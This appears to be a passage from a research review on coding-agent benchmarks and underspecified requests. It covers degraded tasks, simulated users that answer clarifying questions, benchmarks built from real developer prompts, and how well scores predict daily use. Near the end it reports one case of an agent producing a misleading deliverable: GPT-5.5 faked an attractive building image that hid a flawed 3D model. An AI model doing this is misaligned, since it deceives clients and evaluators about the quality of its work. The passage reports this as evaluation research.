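MiMo V2.5 Pro trailed Qwen3.7 Plus by 1.0 point on the original text and led by 0.5 on the sparse requests, but this 1.5-point shift is less certain than it looks. Kim and colleagues report a shift of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), using a calculation that counts a task as resolved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They report this test for only one of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, and about one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance. The safest reading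 is that several models have nearly the same ability and that changing the text can reorder them.

The ranking of the models changed much more in AM-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models on complete requests, but they came fourth and fifth of five when success rates were averaged over the six degraded versions, with 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8%. The order stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated the scores with answers to the models' questions included, so unanswered questions probably don't explain the GPT models' drop.

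The two results are compatible. When a request omits things that the agent can mostly find or infer, success still depends largely on programming ability, so the models that program better still score higher. AM-Bench removes things that agents can't find, so its scores depend more on what a model does when the goal or the rules are missing.

### Tests written for a different request

All these experiments evaluate an agent's work on the degraded task by the standard of the complete one. This makes the comparison possible, but an agent can fail even when it follows a reasonable interpretation of the request it received.

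If the full request for a daily download limit specifies that the day ends at midnight, the hidden tests will check for midnight. An agent that never saw this detail might instead count 24 hours from the first download, implement that interpretation flawlessly and get no credit. Another agent might choose midnight without thinking about it and pass.

A simple model shows why the score can't separate the two causes of failure. Let *a* be the probability that the agent can correctly program the reading it has chosen, and *g* the probability that the tests accept that reading. Then, if the two are independent,

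resolution rate = *a* × *g*

With a complete version, *g* should be close to 1. If the agent has *a* = 0.50 and the degraded version lowers *g* to 0.86, the rate falls from 50% to 43%, a relative loss of 14%, even though the agent programs just as well as before. This is about the average loss in RealSWE. The same loss would result if *g* stayed at 1 and *a* fell to 0.43 because the agent more often failed to find the bug. In the first case the user should say more about what they want, but in the second a better agent might succeed with the same request.

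The tasks with missing constraints in AM-Bench are the extreme case. Agents finished 77.5% of them, slightly more than with complete requests, but their success rate was zero because they broke rules they had not been told about. Without the separate completion figure, the agents would seem completely unable to do the work. Counting these runs as failures is defensible, since an agent that opens someone's protected files has done harm whether or not the request forbade it. But if the rule was an arbitrary preference, the agent could not have been expected to guess it.

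An agent can also fail unfairly because it doesn't know the function names the tests use, and RealSWE handles this problem better than an earlier experiment did. When Deng and colleagues removed both the requirements and the list of function names from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5's resolution rate fell by about two thirds. In RealSWE, Kim and colleagues left that list available in a separate document wherever the original task had one, so the agent can look up a function's name even when the request doesn't describe what the function should do. This probably explains part of the difference between the two losses, although the models and tasks also differed.

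Luck can also raise a score. In one Ambig-SWE task, the summary concerned how software should interpret two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder listed several conventions, including one that reads 69 to 99 as the twentieth century and another that uses a moving 50-year window. It treated the existing cutoff at 70 as arbitrary and wrote a correct fix. A model that used the other convention would have failed, even though the argument for that choice was about as good. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that such guesses may inflate Qwen 3 Coder's results in the hidden setting. The model may have relied on general knowledge of the standards, or its training data may have included this public repository.

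Repeated runs give some idea of how much chance affects the results. Across the degraded versions in AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases and all three times in only 11.0%. In about 29% of cases, then, the same model had mixed results with the same harness and the same request. Among the tasks that Al-Haque and Johnson studied, 17.7% had mixed results, although most of those tasks allowed more than three attempts, which gave the results more chances to vary. The tasks and models are too different for a close comparison, and agents are inconsistent even with clear instructions. But a mixed result does show that the agent was capable of the task.

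A more direct check would be to read the failed solutions and see whether each one fits the request the agent received. If most do, the agent is failing mainly because it guessed wrong about missing details, rather than because it programs poorly.

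## Asking a simulated user and asking a real one

An agent that guesses wrong about a missing detail could often have avoided the mistake by asking. With a degraded task, researchers can give the complete version to a simulated user, let the agent question it, and measure how much of the lost performance the agent recovers. Real requests don't come with a complete version, and some requesters couldn't supply one.

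### A user who has the whole issue

In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user is GPT-4o, instructed to play a GitHub user who has reported the issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it the full text of the issue, the developers' comments and a list of the files to change. It shares only information that directly relates to the agent's question, and otherwise replies, "I don't have that information." The agent can message it at most three times, but can ask several questions each time.

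The comments and the list of files given to the simulated user go beyond the issue, so this design doesn't fully preserve the limits of what the original reporter knew, though Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that it does. When Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the `InheritDocstrings` code was, it was given the exact path, `astropy/utils/misc.py`. Many reporters couldn't have answered, since they often don't even know which component a bug is in. In other ways the simulated user knows less than a person would. DeepSeek-V2 asked whether any existing tests showed the problem and got no answer, though a person could have opened the repository and looked.

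In this part of the experiment, the agents were also told in the prompt that the user had further helpful details and that they should ask about them. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its resolution rate with complete issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. These figures measure how well a model asks questions and uses the answers after being told that the request is incomplete.

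### Noticing that something is missing

To test whether models notice missing information without help, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the complete issue or the summary, chosen at random, and allowed it to ask questions. They tried three prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate prompt told it to check for missing information before starting, and the strong prompt told it that success depended on having all the details. A model was correct if it asked questions about a summary or asked none about a complete issue, so guessing would score 50%. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

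| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% only with the strong prompt. With the other two prompts, it asked no questions about more than 40% of the summaries. Llama 3.1 asked too often, and with the moderate prompt it asked questions about 95% of the complete issues.

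Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the prompts, though it was able to. When the researchers forced it through a step that allowed only questions, it asked about six per issue, more than any other model. They attribute the earlier lack of questions to a rigid routine for SWE-bench tasks. Its score may reflect training for this kind of benchmark as much as a failure to notice missing information.

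These two kinds of text should be fairly easy to tell apart, since the summaries are short and contain hardly any code. So a model could do well with a crude rule, such as asking questions whenever a request is short and has little code. That rule would fail on a short but clear feature request, and on a detailed but ambiguous one, such as the request for a limit of five downloads a day. To find the gap in that request, a model has to work through what the program must do and notice that the text leaves one step open. A high score on Ambig-SWE is weak evidence that a model would notice such a gap. A low score is stronger evidence that it wouldn't, since a model that doesn't react to one vague sentence will probably not catch a missing clause in a page of detail.

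LHAW is closer to the harder test because it deletes only one or two segments of a task. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user questions and counted how often the agents used it. On the SWE-bench Pro variants, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These models, all from late 2025, asked much more on the MCP-Atlas tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash asked in half its runs. Perhaps they asked less on the coding tasks because a code repository offers more places to look for an answer, or perhaps training on coding benchmarks has made them less likely to ask.

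GPT-5.2 asked questions too often. Of the 100 SWE-bench Pro variants, 35 were benign, meaning that agents had managed without the missing segment. Even if GPT-5.2 asked in every run on the other 65, it must have asked in nearly half of its runs on the benign ones. But its questions raised the share of variants it solved at least once in three attempts from 69% to 91%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to judge. It must have asked no question in about two thirds or more of its runs on the 31 outcome-critical variants, where all earlier runs had failed. But when it could not ask, it solved 79 of the 100 variants at least once, which must include at least 10 of the outcome-critical ones. New runs may succeed despite missing information that made all earlier runs fail, so some of its decisions not to ask were justified.

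Deleting details may also create gaps that are easier to notice than the ones people leave. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase, agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when the detail was deleted completely, they could recognize that something was missing. A request like "saving is broken again" also has a vague phrase where the details should be.

ClarEval tests what agents ask rather than whether they ask. Each of its small programming problems leaves something out, so an agent isn't penalized for always asking. A fixed script plays the user, so every agent gets the same test. Some of the scripted replies are incomplete or raise a new ambiguity. Li and colleagues tested eleven agents. The best, which they call GPT5-Coder, covered 87% of the key questions in its first reply but only 66% of the missing technical constraints. Over a whole conversation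 it recovered 95% of those constraints, taking an average of about 1.5 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. The results suggest that strong models can find the right question when they are expected to ask one.

The way researchers set up an agent can matter as much as the model. In *Ask or Assume?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% on the underspecified tasks when a separate agent looked for gaps, but only 61.2% as a standard single agent. The two-agent system also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The same model hardly ever asked questions on LHAW's coding tasks, so that was probably at least partly its default behavior.

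### Which questions a user can answer

A good question must also be one the user can answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 degraded issues. GPT-5 then compared each question with the complete and degraded versions of the issue. A question was answerable if only the complete version contained the requested information, unanswerable if neither version did, and redundant if the degraded version already did.

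Answerable questions tended to ask for something concrete the user could copy or do, such as sharing a stack trace, naming the Python version, supplying a ten-line script that shows the bug, or running a test command and pasting the output. Unanswerable ones tended to be about the program's internals, such as the order in which its middleware runs, or to require a judgment, such as which version would be best. Asking more questions didn't keep raising the success rate, and the share that was answerable fell as the number of questions grew.

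This advice is sensible, but the definition behind it counts a question as answerable only if the full issue contains the answer, and a user may know more than they wrote down. For an issue about stray spaces in PDF files produced by Sphinx, GPT-5 nano asked whether the spaces also appeared in the HTML output and with other programming languages. The judge marked this as unanswerable because the full issue didn't mention it, though the reporter could have built the HTML pages and checked. Questions about preferences have the same problem. If the issue never specifies what to do with an empty list, "What should happen if the list is empty?" counts as unanswerable, even though it may be the best question an agent could ask. The definition can also count a question as answerable when a real user couldn't answer it, because a reporter who left out a stack trace may not know how to find one. The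 researchers acknowledge that real users may be able to answer more or less than the full issue suggests.

They used the same idea to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. It first learned from 3,000 examples, and was then rewarded for questions that were not redundant or generic, could be answered from the complete issue, and asked for the kinds of information that had mattered most in the deletion experiment. A separate agent, Seed OSS 36B, received the answers and did the coding.

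On 250 degraded issues, the agent resolved 22.4% without asking questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's and 41.6% with the complete issues. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues, so the two are effectively equal, even though CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions (an average of 3.0 per issue, compared with 5.1). Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, so GPT-5 got nearly two useful answers per issue and CLARITI just over one.

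CLARITI probably gained by asking about different things than GPT-5 did. It asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. This focus on errors may help less with developers' prompts, which for bugs usually describe the problem but not the desired behavior. CLARITI asked about the desired behavior in 17% of its questions, compared with 22% for GPT-5. Its training suits issues from which researchers removed information at random, and a model trained on the gaps that developers leave might need to prioritize different questions.

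The evidence that answerability drives success is also mixed. When the researchers trained a version without the answerability reward, the agent resolved only 24.4% of the issues, a loss of 12 points. They concluded that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by cluttering its context, but the share of answerable questions had dropped only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the loss. An earlier stage of CLARITI asked a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the final model, yet the agent resolved only 24.2% of the issues with its questions.

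### When there is no complete version

In a degraded task, the answer to the agent's question exists, and the agent only has to get it from the simulated user. Some real requests are similar, such as when a developer knows exactly what the output should look like but didn't bother to write it down. In other cases, the answer exists but the requester doesn't have it. The cause of a crash may be in a log on somebody else's computer, and a real user may need days to get it, while the simulated user replies at once or not at all.

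Some questions don't have an answer yet when the agent asks them. The owner of the download site, for example, may never have thought about when a day ends. If asked, they may pick midnight because the agent mentioned it first, or ask which option is less work. Either reply is fine, but it is a decision made during the conversation, not a detail missing from an earlier specification. The same is true of some GitHub issues, such as the scikit-learn one whose author couldn't have known the wording of a warning because the maintainers hadn't chosen it yet.

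Naturally ambiguous requests have no complete version that researchers could use to measure how much the missing information hurts an agent's performance. If researchers wrote one afterwards from the accepted fix, they would be treating one of several acceptable outcomes as what the person wanted all along, and an agent that proposed a different but equally welcome solution would fail.

People also decide what they want by looking at what the agent has done. In the SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a finished plan before starting work makes up only 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupts. A finished plan is a natural place to stop, which explains part of the difference. But it also gives the user something specific to object to, which may bring out preferences that a direct question wouldn't.

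### The people in the SWE-chat logs

Baumann and colleagues' user types suggest how different requesters would respond to questions. Expert nitpickers make precise corrections, vague requesters give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, and mind changers change the goal itself. One mind changer first wanted to hide a command and later to remove it.

In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users were nitpickers in 47% of sessions in the April 2026 data and 36.7% in the larger September release. In the September data, users were mind changers in 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions.

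The simulated user in Ambig-SWE is most like a nitpicker, because it has a stable goal and exact information. A vague requester might answer the same question with "whatever you think is best", and a mind changer's answer may be out of date an hour later. The model that assigned these labels was told to label users as vague requesters if they mostly give short commands, confirm suggestions or pick from options, so a decisive person who chooses between the two alternatives an agent offers could end up in that group.

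Agents seldom find out which type they are dealing with. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and the rate hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues note that Anthropic measured a much higher rate. In the April data, agents asked in 6.0% of turns when the prompt called for writing or changing code, and in 2.6% when it called for explaining or testing code. The 6.0% figure is the better comparison for a coding benchmark, but it is still low.

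A low rate of asking questions isn't necessarily a fault, as many prompts are clear and agents can look up much of what is missing. Failing to ask also does less harm in daily use than in an experiment. The simulated user speaks only when asked, so an agent that doesn't ask gets no information from it, while real users often volunteer corrections. An earlier question could have elicited some of those corrections, but others come from people who changed their minds or saw a mistake that no question would have prevented.

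### How simulated users differ from people

The most direct comparisons of simulated and real users use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks rather than programming tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent. The models were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information up front and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

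Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as users for τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Compared with real users, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately.

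Only part of this applies to degraded coding tasks. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user can't reveal too much at the start, because the opening request is fixed and the user only answers questions, but the lack of pushback does carry over. The 9-point spread is about as large as the gain from adding a second agent in *Ask or Assume?*, which is a reason for caution about absolute scores, though it matters less when every agent faces the same simulated user. Both studies may also understate the problem, because their participants had assigned tasks with settled goals, unlike a developer who is still deciding what they want.

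In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators picked the simulated user as the real one in 46% of judgments, which suggests that a simulated user can pass for a person in coding tasks. But a simulated user that sounds like a particular developer may not give the answers that developer would have given. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tries to get closer to those answers by extracting a user's intents, criteria and conditions from a recorded session, so that the simulated user can react to work the real one never saw. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes simulated users that vary in clarity, consistency and expertise, and argues that building them will still require data from real people.

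Vijayvargiya and colleagues can fairly reply to much of this criticism that their simulated user is meant to supply missing information under controlled conditions, not to imitate people. Researchers can then see what an agent asks for and what it does with the answer. On this reading, the finding that most models rarely ask without encouragement still holds, because it concerns what happens before anyone replies, and the SWE-chat logs support it. The finding that Claude Sonnet 4 makes better use of answers than Llama 3.1 also holds, at least for users who have answers to give. The size of the benefit doesn't transfer, because it was measured with a requester who has all the details and supplies them immediately. Most real requesters will do worse, though a few will do better because they can run the program again or settle a point that the issue doesn't cover.

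These experiments also leave out the burden a question places on the person answering it. Pu and colleagues examined this by varying how they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas tasks, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. With fewer questions, the gain in the agent's average score for partial progress fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. Since the executive was only a sentence in the prompt, the experiment shows how the agent responds to a description of its user, but not how many interruptions a real user would tolerate.

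## Benchmarks built from requests developers really made

Benchmarks can use prompts that developers typed during their own work, so researchers don't have to imitate people's omissions. But these prompts come without tests or an agreed right answer, so researchers have to base their standard of correctness on what happened afterwards, usually on the code the developer accepted. This limits which prompts can become tasks and makes ambiguous ones less likely to be included.

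### One prompt and one merged change

REAP, the pipeline that Jha and colleagues built at Meta, starts from the logs of an internal coding assistant. The assistant records which generated code developers accept and keep, so REAP can link a conversation to the change that the developer later merged. To make a task, REAP reverts that change in the current codebase and gives an agent the developer's prompt, word for word. The agent's change counts as correct if it passes the tests. The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks, more of them in Hack, Meta's programming language, than in any other language.

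Those tasks were filtered from tens of thousands of merged changes. REAP drops any change that took more than one conversation, and for Harvest the researchers also dropped conversations with more than one developer prompt. A language model then sorts the prompts into 17 types and discards those that tests can't grade, such as requests to explain code or adjust the look of a page. For each remaining change, REAP collects tests that the change may affect, has a model discard those that don't depend on the changed code, and runs the rest three times on the reverted code. The first two runs only warm up the system, and a test qualifies if it fails on the third.

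Jha and colleagues use the one-conversation rule partly to help ensure that the request "is not underspecified at the time of evaluation". If a developer needed three conversations to get a change, no single prompt describes it. They also acknowledge that the whole process drops ambiguous and underspecified requests, so the scores probably reflect clearer tasks than Meta's developers usually set. When two of the researchers checked 50 prompts that the model had accepted as testable, they still found three ambiguous ones with no clear expected outcome.

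Because Harvest includes only single prompts, every prompt in it once led to a merged change without a second message, although the developer may have edited the code by hand. An agent has therefore already handled each request, at least in part. Degraded tasks, by contrast, are often kept because agents fail on them. Harvest probably understates the harm done by unclear requests, whereas degraded tasks may overstate it.

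The remaining prompts still differ considerably from GitHub issues. Besides unexplained internal names and requests to copy an existing pattern, Jha and colleagues found many prompts that began with something a recent change had broken. In one, a search filter had stopped working, and the developer pointed to a file and asked the agent to make the filter work the same way. In others, developers gave the agent a written plan or asked it to submit the change and assign reviewers. Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and new features were the most common tasks, ahead of bug fixes. REAP therefore preserves much of the natural wording and variety, although it removes many of the unclear requests.

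Five models attempted each Harvest task three times, and their average resolution rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a percentage point, less than the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower.

The best model failed on about 42% of prompts that had once been enough. Hand edits and the tests could each explain some of these failures. Half of the tasks have only one test that must go from failing to passing, and REAP accepts tests that the merged change altered. Such a test can depend on a name or message that the developer never mentioned. Jha and colleagues discuss the opposite error, in which a narrow fix passes the test without doing what the developer wanted, and expect it to be rare.

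Harvest has no complete versions of its prompts, so its scores don't measure how much a fuller prompt would have helped. But one experiment comes close to a paired comparison on natural requests. Jha and colleagues ran an agent on the same prompts with and without background documents in which Meta's developers describe their conventions and build system. The documents raised a basic agent's resolution rate by 6.4 points. They didn't help an agent with about three times as many tools, and may have hurt it slightly. A well-equipped agent can apparently find most of the context that developers assumed when writing these prompts. The experiment doesn't test the effect of missing information about what the developer wanted, because the documents don't contain it.

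### Replaying a whole session

*SWE-Together* (also from Meta) keeps the kind of session that Harvest leaves out. A session must contain several real user messages, so an opening request can be vague if the developer clarified it later. The researchers started with 11,260 recorded sessions from four public collections, just over half of them from SWE-chat, and turned 109 (0.97%) into tasks.

Simple rules first removed sessions without enough conversation or code changes, sessions in private or immature repositories, and sessions where the user had written most of the final code. A language model then rejected work that depended on anything outside the repository, such as a live service or a private password. For each remaining session, an agent tried to rebuild the repository as it had been and write checks for the result. The researchers wanted a clear user goal and an observable outcome,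 but the 0.97% doesn't measure how many sessions lacked these, because a session with a clear goal was also removed if the user sent only one message.

A new agent can't be sent the original user's messages in order, because it may make different mistakes. "Undo what you did to the settings file" makes no sense if the agent never touched that file. So the researchers first extract from the recorded session what the user wanted, what constraints they set and what prompted each message. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user receives a summary of the agent's work. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at something external. This is much closer to daily use than Ambig-SWE, where the simulated user speaks only when the agent asks.

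Four annotators compared pairs of sessions on the same tasks and took the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so they could not reliably tell the two apart. This is probably because the simulated user takes its aims and objections from the person it imitates and speaks only when something calls for it, so patterns typical of a language model have few chances to show.

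A convincing simulated user can still omit requests. When the researchers matched the simulated messages to the original requests, the messages covered between 71% and 74% of them, with each request weighted by how fully it was expressed. Some omissions are harmless because the agent may have done the work before the user had to ask. Others could lead to the agent being marked down for missing a requirement it was never given.

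SWE-Together grades the final code with a rubric, a weighted list of goals that a model writes before any agent starts. A second model inspects the repository and decides which goals the agent met, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 passed most often, in 63% of runs, and MiniMax-2.7 least often, in 40%. Opus 4.8 also needed fewer corrections, averaging 1.38 per session compared with 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7. The simulated user corrects the agent when the work goes wrong, so weaker agents will almost inevitably receive more corrections, but the count still gives some idea of how much effort an agent requires from its user.

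The researchers could extract an original solution for 93 tasks, and these solutions passed only about 78% of the time. Some were incomplete or wrong. But about 35% of the unmet goals were about how the work was done, such as explaining the cause of a bug before editing, which no code change can show. Even in sessions chosen for their clear goals, it was hard to write down what the user had wanted in a form a grader could apply.

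*SWE-Together* acknowledges that its design works best with clearly defined goals and gives limited coverage to ambiguous, open-ended tasks. It does include requirements that came up late, which most degraded tasks lack. However, the simulated user's requests come from the recorded session. A developer who asked for a smaller menu after seeing a large one might have asked for something else if the first agent had built a sidebar, and the recording can't show what.

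### Short prompts and private grading

Cursor makes its benchmark tasks with a tool called Cursor Blame, which traces committed code back to the request that an agent was working on when it wrote the code. Jain (2026) describes the result in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* as a natural pairing of a developer's query with a correct solution. The task descriptions are intentionally short. Cursor reports that its reference solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Judging by the medians, Cursor's descriptions have roughly two characters per changed line, compared with over a hundred in those benchmarks. Attached files and logs make up for some of the difference, but the agent must still make many more decisions.

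Jain argues that most requests from developers allow many valid solutions, so either fixed tests reject some good work or the benchmark's makers add artificial requirements until only one solution is left. CursorBench therefore uses agents as graders. They can accept a design that differs from the committed code, which is an advantage for short requests. Outsiders can't check how often the graders accept wrong solutions, because the tasks are private.

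Cursor also treats ambiguity partly as a separate subject. In March 2026, it had an additional evaluation for ambiguous prompts, with rubrics written for selected cases. Its leaderboard lists "intent understanding" problems among the additions in CursorBench 4.0. Ambiguous requests can therefore be put back into a benchmark when someone decides in advance what a good response would be.

Cursor has a commercial interest in CursorBench's results. SpaceX bought the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and Cursor sells Grok models that it trains with SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.7* advertises that model's CursorBench score of 48.6%. The current ranking doesn't obviously favor Cursor's models, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4%. In March, Cursor's Composer 2 came second of ten models on CursorBench but fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark. The higher rank on CursorBench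 isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because Cursor had trained Composer 2 on work like its users'.

Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for other companies to train on them, but the benchmark's owner can still do so by accident. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that a snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally entered that model's training data, giving it an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the model's score out of the announcement. The research group Epoch AI lists CursorBench results but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent check. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings agree with measurements from live use better than public benchmarks do, but this is also Cursor's own finding.

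### Benchmark tasks with realistic users

Other researchers keep a benchmark's tasks and tests and make only the conversation more natural. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapts 75 fully specified tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. A simulated user has the full specification, opens with a brief request and then adds requirements one at a time. The user can read the agent's files, and its manner is modeled on the expert nitpickers in the SWE-chat logs.

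Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 50.7% of the tasks when it received all the requirements at once and 26.7% when it received them in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Most of the loss came from receiving the task through conversation, and only a small part from the nitpicking. Opus 4.8 resolved 29.3% with a neutral user, who supplied the requirements when asked, and 22.7% with the nitpicking user played by the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the neutral user than with the full text (25.3% against 21.3%), but the difference is three tasks.

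These losses don't measure how much vague requests hurt performance. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the reasons for failure, about a third of the labels were for technical mistakes and another third were for requirements that the agent had been given earlier and forgot. About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, so the agent lost credit for something it had no way to find out, as can also happen with a degraded task. The opening messages also aren't always very vague. In the published example, the simulated user's first message includes a pasted specification.

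*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) converts all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into conversations with a simulated user. A language model paraphrases each issue's title as an opening message, and a second prompt removes details that might let an agent complete the task without asking questions. This is also a form of degradation, but the simulated user is given only the issue text, without the developers' comments or the list of files that Ambig-SWE provided, so its information is closer to what the original reporter had.

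The scores depended heavily on how the agent was set up. GPT-5 resolved 47.5% of the tasks with a standard agent program and 58.0% when it was instructed to list what it didn't know and ask about it. GPT-5 mini rose from 34.3% to 58.8%, catching up with the larger model. King and Flanigan conclude that programming ability and skill in dialogue don't always go together.

*SWE-DIVE* (2026) also draws on SWE-chat's user types, including the vague requester, but the original task still determines success. An agent told to "do whatever you think is best" can therefore fail for following that instruction. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* changes the mix of activities instead. It splits a benchmark's prompt over several turns and adds questions about the repository that have checkable answers, until the session resembles those of a chosen group of users. This can make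 the session more varied, but its goal remains just as fixed because the method keeps the verified tasks and tests.

### Why automatic grading favors clear requests

Another project at Meta shows how grading pushes researchers to remove unclear requests. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) made tasks from merged changes, using each change's title and summary as the request. GPT-5.5 graded the agents' work by comparing it with the merged code. Engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts and judged five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for missing details that weren't in the request, such as particular values or priorities. The researchers plan to filter out or rewrite such tasks, which would make the grading fairer but also make the requests clearer than the ones people write.

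Removing the reference solution from grading doesn't solve the problem. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that compared the code only with the request, and it passed 90% to 100% of each model's attempts on about 50 tasks, compared with 64% to 73% for the normal grader. Many of the additional passes may have been reasonable readings of an incomplete request, or the grader may have been too lenient. Finding out would require deciding what each request allowed, which is hard when the request is ambiguous.

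Suppose the owner of the download site writes "The download limit is wrong, please fix it," an agent raises the limit from five to ten, and the owner is satisfied. A test based on the accepted code will require ten, although the owner might have been just as happy with eight or no limit. Researchers can keep the task and unfairly fail reasonable solutions, or they can remove the ambiguity by adding the number ten to the request or dropping the task.

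Filters also remove requests for reasons unrelated to clarity. Baumann and colleagues found that developers most often wanted to understand existing code, and such requests produce no code change to test. A vague request that the developer gave up on has no accepted solution. Because these filters act together, the retention rates don't measure how much ambiguity was lost.

The designs lose different things, and each holds something different fixed:

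| Design | Opening request | What stays fixed | What decides success | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded tasks | A clear text with parts removed or blurred | The task and its tests, while the information varies | Usually the complete version's tests | The gaps that people naturally leave |
| Harvest | A developer's prompt, word for word | The prompt and the merged change | Tests related to that change | Requests that needed a second prompt |
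| SWE-Together | A developer's first message | The original user's aims and objections | A rubric written in advance | Open-ended goals, and wishes that depend on what the agent built |
| CursorBench | A short request from a Cursor session | The request and the committed solution | Grading agents | Outside checks on tasks and grading |
| SWE-Interact, Dialogue-SWEBench | A message written by a model | The complete requirements and the original tests | The original tests (and rubrics in some tasks) | The developer's own wording and omissions |

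Degraded tasks are still better for measuring the effect of a missing fact, because they allow paired comparisons. Harvest and SWE-Together are better for testing whether an agent can handle requests as developers write them, as long as the developer had a fairly definite result in mind. Neither approach covers requests from developers who hadn't yet decided what they wanted. Those developers could still say whether they liked a result, but researchers would have to ask them during the work or show them each new agent's attempt.

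## What benchmark scores predict about agents in daily use

People use benchmark scores to make different kinds of predictions, and the same benchmark can be reliable for one kind and misleading for another. A manager deciding how much work to hand to an agent wants to know how often it will succeed. A developer choosing between two agents only needs to know which one is better. A company that builds an agent wants to know whether a change that raises its score will also help users.

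### A correct ranking with the wrong success rate

Suppose that 80% of requests in daily use are clear and 20% are unclear (these numbers are invented), and that a benchmark contains only unclear requests but is otherwise perfectly realistic.

| Agent | Success on clear requests | Success on unclear requests (benchmark score) | Success in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 62% |
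| C | 85% | 25% | 73% |

Agent A's success rate in daily use is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. The benchmark correctly ranks A ahead of B, but anyone who read the scores as success rates in daily use would expect both agents to fail far more often than they do. The benchmark wrongly ranks agent C last. C has the highest success rate in daily use because it does best on the clear requests that make up most of the work.

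Suppose A's developers make it ask questions before every task. On the benchmark, a simulated user answers them all, and A's score rises from 40% to 55%. In daily use, only a fifth of requests are unclear, so A's success rate rises by just 3 points, or by 1.5 if real users' answers help half as much. Everyone with a clear request also gets unnecessary questions.

The Remote Labor Index is a real case of a correct ranking with inflated scores. It tests agents on paid freelance projects, from floor plans to web apps, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators accepted 8.3% of projects from Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% from GPT-5.5. An AI judge ranked the models correctly, but its scores were about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8 (roughly 21%) and almost three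 times too high for GPT-5.5 (roughly 19%). In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

Even an accurate success rate applies only to a particular mix of work at a particular time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

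### Outcomes in the SWE-chat logs

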